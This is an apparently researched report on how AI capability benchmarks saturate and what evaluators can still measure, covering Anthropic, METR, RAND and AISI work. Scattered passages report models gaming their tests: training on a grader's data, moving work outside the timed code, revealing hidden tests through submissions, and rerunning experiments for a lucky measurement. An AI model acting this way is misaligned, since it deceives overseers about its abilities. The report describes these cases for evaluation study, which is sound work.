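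On one automated test, though, Mythos Preview did worse than two earlier Claude models. The test requires a model to design DNA fragments that both assemble correctly and get past suppliers' screening, and Mythos Preview could achieve either but not reliably both. A more capable model doesn't necessarily improve at everything, although the simplest form of item response theory assumes that a single ability governs the chance of passing every question.

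### Cyber

Scores on cyber tests rose very quickly. In AISI's testing, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. A pass rate near 50% can be very informative, but the next few improvements may take models most of the way to the maximum.

By April 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's existing cyber tests and the outside tests the company knew of. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles ten times each, and the model solved all 35 on every attempt. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the leading models, and its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 has no section on Cybench.

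Even with a perfect record, the model's true success rate on similar puzzles could be as low as 92%. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle are not independent, so the evidence is closer to 35 successes than to 350. When scores are near the maximum, grading errors can also matter as much as differences in skill. Anthropic corrected earlier Cybench results after finding that it had marked some successful solutions as wrong.

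Harder tests still separated the models. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks in which an agent gets a general description of a known weakness in real open-source software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded at 83% of them, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so many tasks, sampling error can't plausibly explain Mythos Preview's lead.

Anthropic found an even larger difference when it asked models to exploit weaknesses in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview was far more successful than Opus 4.6, which had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work. When Anthropic removed the two most useful weaknesses, which should have made the test harder, Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had been wasting effort on those two because it could recognise them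 as promising but couldn't exploit them. A task's difficulty can therefore depend on how a model approaches it, which a single difficulty score doesn't capture.

Outside testers also report that public tests no longer keep up with the models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He called the benchmarks "useless", but he has a commercial interest in saying so because his company sells a different kind of testing. Armadin's agents had extra training and help from human experts, so the underlying models might not have done as well alone.

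### AI research

Anthropic had used a suite of automated research tasks to rule out that its models could dramatically speed up AI research. It converted some of the scores into the hours a skilled person would need to get the same result.

| Task | Level and equivalent human work | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up language-model training | More than 4-fold: 4 to 8 hours | 16.5-fold | 34-fold | 51.9-fold |
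| Train a four-legged robot | Above 12 points: 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | Error below 5.3: 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler | 90% of complex tests: 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

On the language-model task, Opus 4.5 already scored about four times the threshold Anthropic had set. The score roughly doubled with Opus 4.6 and rose by another half with Mythos Preview, so the task provided no reassurance about any of the three models. It could still separate them because it measures speedup, which has no maximum. By contrast, Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations.

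Mythos Preview reached the four-hour and eight-hour levels wherever Anthropic had set them, and missed only the 40-hour level for the compiler. Anthropic decided the suite no longer provided evidence that models were below the threshold. It also excluded some runs for cheating. In the forecasting task, the model found the data the grader would use and trained on it. In the language-model task, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. A score near the top needs this kind of checking because it may reflect a fault in the test.

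With most of these tests saturated, Anthropic based its verdict about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original risk report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

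In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also said that its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, adds that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

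Models had not yet reached the ceiling of CoBench, one of the tests in the August report. The unreleased Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher on it than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz notes that the two were only 1.5 points apart on Anthropic's general capability index, a gap he equates to about a month of progress. The difference on CoBench was larger partly because the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. A model's chance of passing the remaining problems is therefore closer to the middle of the scale, where differences in ability show up more clearly.

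### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks covering general skills such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation.

The saturation index measures how close the top five models' scores are on a test. It equals e^(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is near 1 when the top five models are closer together than the margin of error, and near 0 when they are well separated. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

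Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so their index could be high even if five models clustered around 40%. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which models have become hard to tell apart but could still improve a great deal. They acknowledge that the available data often can't separate the two. "Nearly half" is therefore the share of benchmarks that show signs of saturation, and better models may still raise the scores on some of them.

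The figure also depends on how the margin of error is calculated. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the top and fifth models score 95% and 93%. Their method treats the test as if it had 20 questions and gives an index of 0.93, which is very high. Using all 400 questions would give 0.24, which is low. When they used the full number of questions across their benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of benchmarks remained in the same category.

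The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the trend in the simple comparison was modest and not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula accounts for the margin of error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Size still matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, because good questions about hazardous work are expensive and the tests are often small.

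Neither keeping the questions private nor asking for open answers instead of offering options made a clear difference, although only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA may therefore give models extra room to improve for only a short time. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

### The questions that still separate models

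A nearly saturated test may still contain useful questions. Suppose a biology test has 90 questions that every leading model answers correctly and 10 hard ones. Model A answers two of the hard questions correctly and Model B answers seven. Their overall scores, 92% and 97%, look similar, but their scores on the hard questions are 20% and 70%.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 report for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory to look for such questions. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative, but that a set of harder ones still separated the models. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

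This is good evidence that existing biology tests can still measure differences between models. It is also worrying, because the models are improving at the tasks that may matter most to the risk. An overall score would understate that improvement if most of the questions were easy.

Evaluators also have to check whether a hard question is broken. If the answer key is wrong, strong models may fail as often as weak ones. The question would look very difficult, but its discrimination would be close to zero, or negative if the strong models usually gave the correct answer and got no credit for it. Evaluators can find such questions by plotting results against model ability, but not from the pass rate alone.

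Broken questions can also make scores level off below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model stuck at 90% on such a benchmark might already be solving every solvable task.

Concentrating on a few good questions makes the measured pass rate less precise. With ten independent questions, the standard error around a 50% pass rate is about 16 percentage points. Evaluators who know which questions are useful may therefore still have too few to compare two models.

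### A top score doesn't show that a model is dangerous

Saturation reflects how well a group of models scores on a test, but the danger also depends on how hard the test is compared with causing the real harm. If the test is easier, high scores can't show that the models have the dangerous capability, and if it is harder, models could become dangerous before they saturate it.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If a valid test covers a clearly defined skill, top scores may show that models have mastered it. But if a test covers only part of a skill, models can reach its ceiling and still have serious weaknesses in the rest.

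More than a dozen experts tried using Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological or chemical attack, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, indicating that it gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts praised its ability to combine published research from several fields, but criticised its overcomplicated plans and its failure to challenge bad assumptions.

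That result wasn't entirely reassuring, since Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model can help with known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts. The ratings therefore distinguished between these two dangers, which high scores on automated tests couldn't do.

Mythos Preview showed a similar contrast in AI research. It could match the result of eight hours of skilled human work on well-defined tasks, but it made errors that Anthropic wouldn't expect from its research staff. While writing a technical tutorial, it made four factual errors that the user had to catch, even though the user had twice asked it to check its facts. After finishing another task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a better measurement by chance. Tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score are easier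 to turn into tests, so a suite made of them can saturate before a model can do the whole job.

Slater makes the same point about cyber. He calls the public benchmarks saturated, but says current tests cover only the "most bare bones fundamentals" and are far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

A saturated test can't show that a model is harmless either. Once a model passes every Cybench puzzle, its successor can't score any higher, even if it is much better at real attacks. Mythos Preview's perfect score couldn't show how far its abilities exceeded the puzzles. Anthropic restricted access to the model because of what it could do to real software, including finding and exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers.

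This is how Anthropic ended up in its "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons. In June it still judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### A forecast for mid-2027

In April 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity thought it likely that by mid-2027, if AI progress continued at its current rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

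One reason is that harder tests take longer and cost more to create. If evaluators wrote 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each one, the human baseline alone would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. The researcher estimated that this could easily cost more than $1 million. Models might also saturate the test before it was ready. Opus 4.6 could already complete more than 80% of METR's own set of long tasks.

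The evidence since then mostly supports the forecast. Anthropic's clearest tests of AI research had saturated by August 2026, and in December 2026 Kovacs reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. Anthropic has not reported the sort of slowdown that would void the researcher's forecast. According to The Next Web, it said in August that its research was significantly faster with Claude writing most of its code, though not yet twice as fast. RAND's hard biology questions don't contradict the forecast, because a question can distinguish between two models that are both good enough to be dangerous.

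A single test from 2026 that could still rule out one dangerous capability in the leading models would disprove the "no benchmark" claim. The most likely candidates are tests that require every step in a long chain to succeed, such as the DNA design test on which Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors. Evaluators would also have to show that the model failed because it lacked the skill, and that an attacker would need that skill.

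The researcher raises a more basic problem with seeking reassurance from another test. If models keep improving, they will eventually have the dangerous capabilities, and then no accurate test could rule those capabilities out. A developer could still write a harder test that its model fails, but the failure would only rule out a more demanding capability than the one the developer was worried about.

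## What can be measured after saturation?

Evaluators can still learn about models that pass the existing tests by writing longer tasks, studying how a model solved the tasks it passed, asking questions with unpublished answers, watching models do real work, or relying on people's judgement. Most of these methods cost more than a quick pass/fail test or are harder for outsiders to check.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
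|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | The length of work a model can complete | Skilled people's time | Too few hard tasks, wrong estimates of their length, cheating |
| Transcripts of passed tasks | Differences in ability between models | Running an AI judge | A new type of model may work differently |
| Unpublished results | Skill at predicting experiments | New laboratory data | Few questions, and predicting a result isn't producing it |
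| Real work | Usefulness to one organisation | Staff time for grading | Staff choose what to delegate |
| Surveys and expert panels | What informed people believe | Experts' time | Few people, who may share the same bias |
| Outside review | Whether the evidence supports the developer's verdict | Months of work and deep access | Redactions and delay |

### The price of a longer test

Fifty tasks of 32 hours each would need 3,200 hours of human baselines, or 80 working weeks, on top of the time to write them. The result would be only moderately precise. If a model failed all 50 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its pass rate for similar tasks would be about 6%.

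Baselines also take more hours as models improve. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of METR's latest results. Evaluators who lengthened the tasks to keep up would have to double the baseline hours just as often. They would need 6,400 hours for the next doubling and about 32,000 for a test written a year later.

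### METR's time horizon

METR puts tasks of many lengths on a single scale by measuring how long they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

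To calculate a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If β is about 0.69, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

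METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group collects its data. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task, looks for cheating, and checks that the agent had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

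Many people misunderstand the name. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped with the mixed group but probably not with the tasks it always failed.

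### Running out of hard tasks

Fitting a time-horizon curve requires tasks that the model fails. METR's expanded suite of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) acknowledged at the time that few of the tasks were still hard for the newest models. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% upper bound of 60 hours.

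The formula shows why the bound was so far from the estimate. With β at 0.69, a model with a 12-hour horizon would pass 92% of one-hour tasks and 43% of 16-hour tasks, while one with a 60-hour horizon would pass 98% and 79%. Only the longest tasks separate the two clearly, so a few lucky or unlucky results on those can move the estimate a great deal. This test therefore couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a week's work.

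Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

A month later, cheating complicated METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in a different way. METR detected more cheating than it had from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as failures could understate the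 model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, but counting them as passes would credit the model with work it hadn't done.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to its suite. On the expanded suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. That is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR had considered the old suite unreliable.

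Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. Estimating a task's length is far cheaper than paying people to spend weeks on it, but any error in the estimate causes an error in the measured time horizon.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's measurements, suggests how large such errors could be. It carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the models' horizons. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17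 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how long they take to double. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model is below a fixed level, which is what a rule-out requires. The trend could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

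The time-horizon scale itself may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon, especially when evaluators add longer tasks.

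METR's open-ended tasks test judgement, which automatic checkers can't easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than usefulness or if they describe different sets of designs. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

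### Watching models do real work

Evaluators can also test judgement by giving models work that an organisation needs done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. By OpenAI's count, agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

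That is much lower than a horizon of a working week would suggest. On the curve used earlier, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap at an 80% success rate. His extrapolations from benchmark scores gave horizons 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's.

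METR has long warned against reading its horizons this way. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and a two-hour task is one that a new hire with no background could do in two hours. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. The lower figures from real work show that passing a tidy task may be only weak evidence that an agent can do a whole job, though they don't show that the benchmark results were wrong.

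Staff also choose which tasks to delegate. The completion rate could stay flat while ability rises if they delegate harder work as models improve. If they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the rate will be higher than the agent would achieve on the rest of the job.

An organisation can avoid some of this by fixing the tasks and the standard in advance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. This sort of test suits Anthropic's threshold for AI research, because that threshold depends partly on whether a model could replace Anthropic's staff. It would be much less useful for biological weapons, because there is no legitimate workplace where evaluators could watch a model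 help build them.

### What correct answers reveal

A pass/fail score leaves out most of what happened during a test. Two models may both solve a hacking puzzle, but one finds the weakness immediately while the other fails with 30 other approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AISI and other institutions, tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder questions.

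The researchers simulated saturation with benchmarks that still had hard questions left. They divided model releases into half-year periods and used the models from one period as references for predicting the abilities of models from the next. Questions that the three strongest reference models all answered correctly went into the "saturated" set, and the rest went into the "unsaturated" set.

The prediction methods received only transcripts from the saturated set in which the model had answered correctly, so they couldn't rely on the number of passes. The researchers used item response theory to measure each new model's true ability on the unsaturated set, then compared it with the prediction. The main experiment covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

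The researchers tried four methods. The first counted simple features of the transcripts, such as length. The second used embeddings, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers. In the third, an AI judge scored each transcript. In the fourth, called pairwise judging, the judge compared two transcripts for evidence of which model was more capable. The researchers then used the reference models, whose abilities they knew, to convert these comparisons into an estimate of the new model's ability.

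Pairwise judging had the lowest average squared error, at 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The other three methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall.

| Domain | Squared error of the baseline | Squared error of pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
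| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models act through tools and their transcripts record more decisions. The cyber tasks included Cybench, which Anthropic had stopped using because Mythos Preview solved every puzzle it was given. This study suggests that the transcripts of those solutions could still help to rank models.

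The 5.3-fold reduction is in squared error, which exaggerates the improvement. After taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5, a 2.3-fold reduction. If a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a discrimination of 1, an error of 0.5 would change the predicted chance to about 62% or 38%. The baseline was also easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which gave an advantage to any method that accounted for progress.

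The researchers next removed parts of the transcripts to find out where the useful information was. Deleting any one third of a transcript made little difference in most domains. But hiding the model's written reasoning multiplied the error by three to four in science, coding and cybersecurity. Hiding the commands and their results multiplied the error by about four in cybersecurity.

This matters for outside evaluators, because companies often don't let them see the reasoning. But even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline on coding tasks for all six closed models the study tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

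### When a new kind of model arrives

The method failed when models changed the way they worked. The first widely available reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, appeared in early 2025 and were much better at mathematics than earlier models. The researchers repeated their test for that period, using models from late 2024 as references. Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.24 for three new models without this kind of reasoning and 6.20 for the five reasoning models.

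The judge always underestimated the ability of reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If the questions have a discrimination of 1, a model that would really pass 90% of the time would appear to pass 31% to 52% of the time. The extra text explained only part of this, since hiding the reasoning cut the error to 3.37, still far above the error for the other models.

Evaluators most need a warning when a new type of model is suddenly much stronger, but in this case the method would have shown little change. Higher ability wasn't the problem in itself, because in the main experiment the error didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the references.

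Pairwise judging also failed after early 2025. In mathematics and science, it was no better than the baseline in four of the ten cases the researchers examined, including mathematics in early 2026.

The researchers could detect these failures because they could check the predictions against the unsaturated questions. Evaluators facing real saturation wouldn't have such questions, so they might not discover a wrong prediction until someone wrote a harder test. Even an accurate prediction would only place a model on a scale of general ability, and evaluators would still have to work out where on that scale a model becomes dangerous.

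The method is cheap, though, because evaluators already have the transcripts. It seems most useful as a warning. If the judge finds that a new model's solutions are much better than its predecessor's, that is a good reason to spend money on a harder test, but finding no difference is only weak reassurance.

### Questions with unpublished answers

Evaluators can also use questions that no model could have seen in training and no expert could look up. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, the model gives probabilities as answers to questions about 21 private experimental results. The experimenters know the outcomes, so nobody has to debate the answer key, whereas experts might debate the answer to a written troubleshooting question.

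Probabilities help because 21 questions are very few. If each question had two possible answers, someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time. If one model gave the correct answer a probability of 60% every time and another gave it 95%, both would score 21 out of 21 on a pass/fail test, but their Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.0025.

Scoring this way doesn't remove the ceiling. Some experiments are hard for anyone to predict, because small differences in materials or handling change the result. If models' scores stopped improving, evaluators might not know whether the models had reached the limit of their ability or the limit of what is predictable. The small number of questions is also still a problem, since 21 results may cover only a few kinds of experiment.

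Each question also requires an experiment, and it loses its value if the result becomes public. Keeping the results private preserves the test but stops outsiders from checking it. Above all, predicting an experiment's result is a different skill from getting the experiment to work. A high score would suggest good scientific judgement, which matters for novel weapons, but it wouldn't show that a team could build anything with the model's help.

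### Asking the staff

When a model saturates the tests, developers ask people who use it what it can do. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a survey that asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

A survey can cover things that no test does, such as whether a model notices that a project is going wrong. But 16 people are a small sample: even if all of them had said no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar researchers who would say yes would be 17%. A larger survey would lower that bound, but it would not show that the majority was right. Colleagues who use the same model on similar projects may all overlook the same ability, and they work for a company that wants to release the model.

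In its May 2026 review, METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer out of 16 (6%) as a no. The mistake makes little difference to the statistics, but readers of the published summary couldn't have spotted it.

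METR's more fundamental objection was that the survey asked whether the model could replace a researcher. A model might substantially speed up AI research long before it could do that, and the speedup alone could add to the risk. Everyone surveyed could therefore correctly answer no even if the model was already accelerating progress.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons. One was that there were no public reports of the model having automated research. This evidence was available only because people had been using the model since its release. A developer deciding whether to release a model won't have such evidence unless it first gives the model to a limited group.

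METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer-grained answers, change the framing and report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

### A verdict from a few experts

The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons may have depended on even fewer people, including only three for chemical weapons. Expert judgement is hard to avoid here, and few people have the relevant knowledge. But a panel that small can reach a different answer depending on who is on it.

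Under the one-third rule that Anthropic applied to the experts' ratings of Mythos Preview, one top rating from a panel of three would be enough to meet the threshold. If half of all suitable specialists would give the top rating, a randomly chosen panel of three would still produce a false negative 12.5% of the time. If only a quarter would, the panel would produce a false positive 58% of the time.

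Real expert panels aren't random samples. Experts whom a company recruits may share contacts, training or views about AI, and those who have learned to use the model well may rate it differently from those who haven't. Adding people from the same circle wouldn't solve this. It would be better to have a separate group recruit its own experts and collect their ratings before they see the company's conclusion.

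### What outside reviewers can add

An outside reviewer can find mistakes that the developer missed, as METR did with the survey, and has less reason to want a particular verdict. But the reviewer needs access to do this well. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took months, Anthropic gave the group extensive access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

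METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. The agreement did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings.

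Even with this access, METR wrote, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

Faster reviews have to rely on less evidence. METR (2026) also assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment before METR approved the final text.

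A good review may still leave the verdict in dispute. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, which is met when AI doubles the rate of progress. After reading METR's public report, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thought Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Those who have seen the redacted evidence are best placed to settle the disagreement, but they can't publish it.
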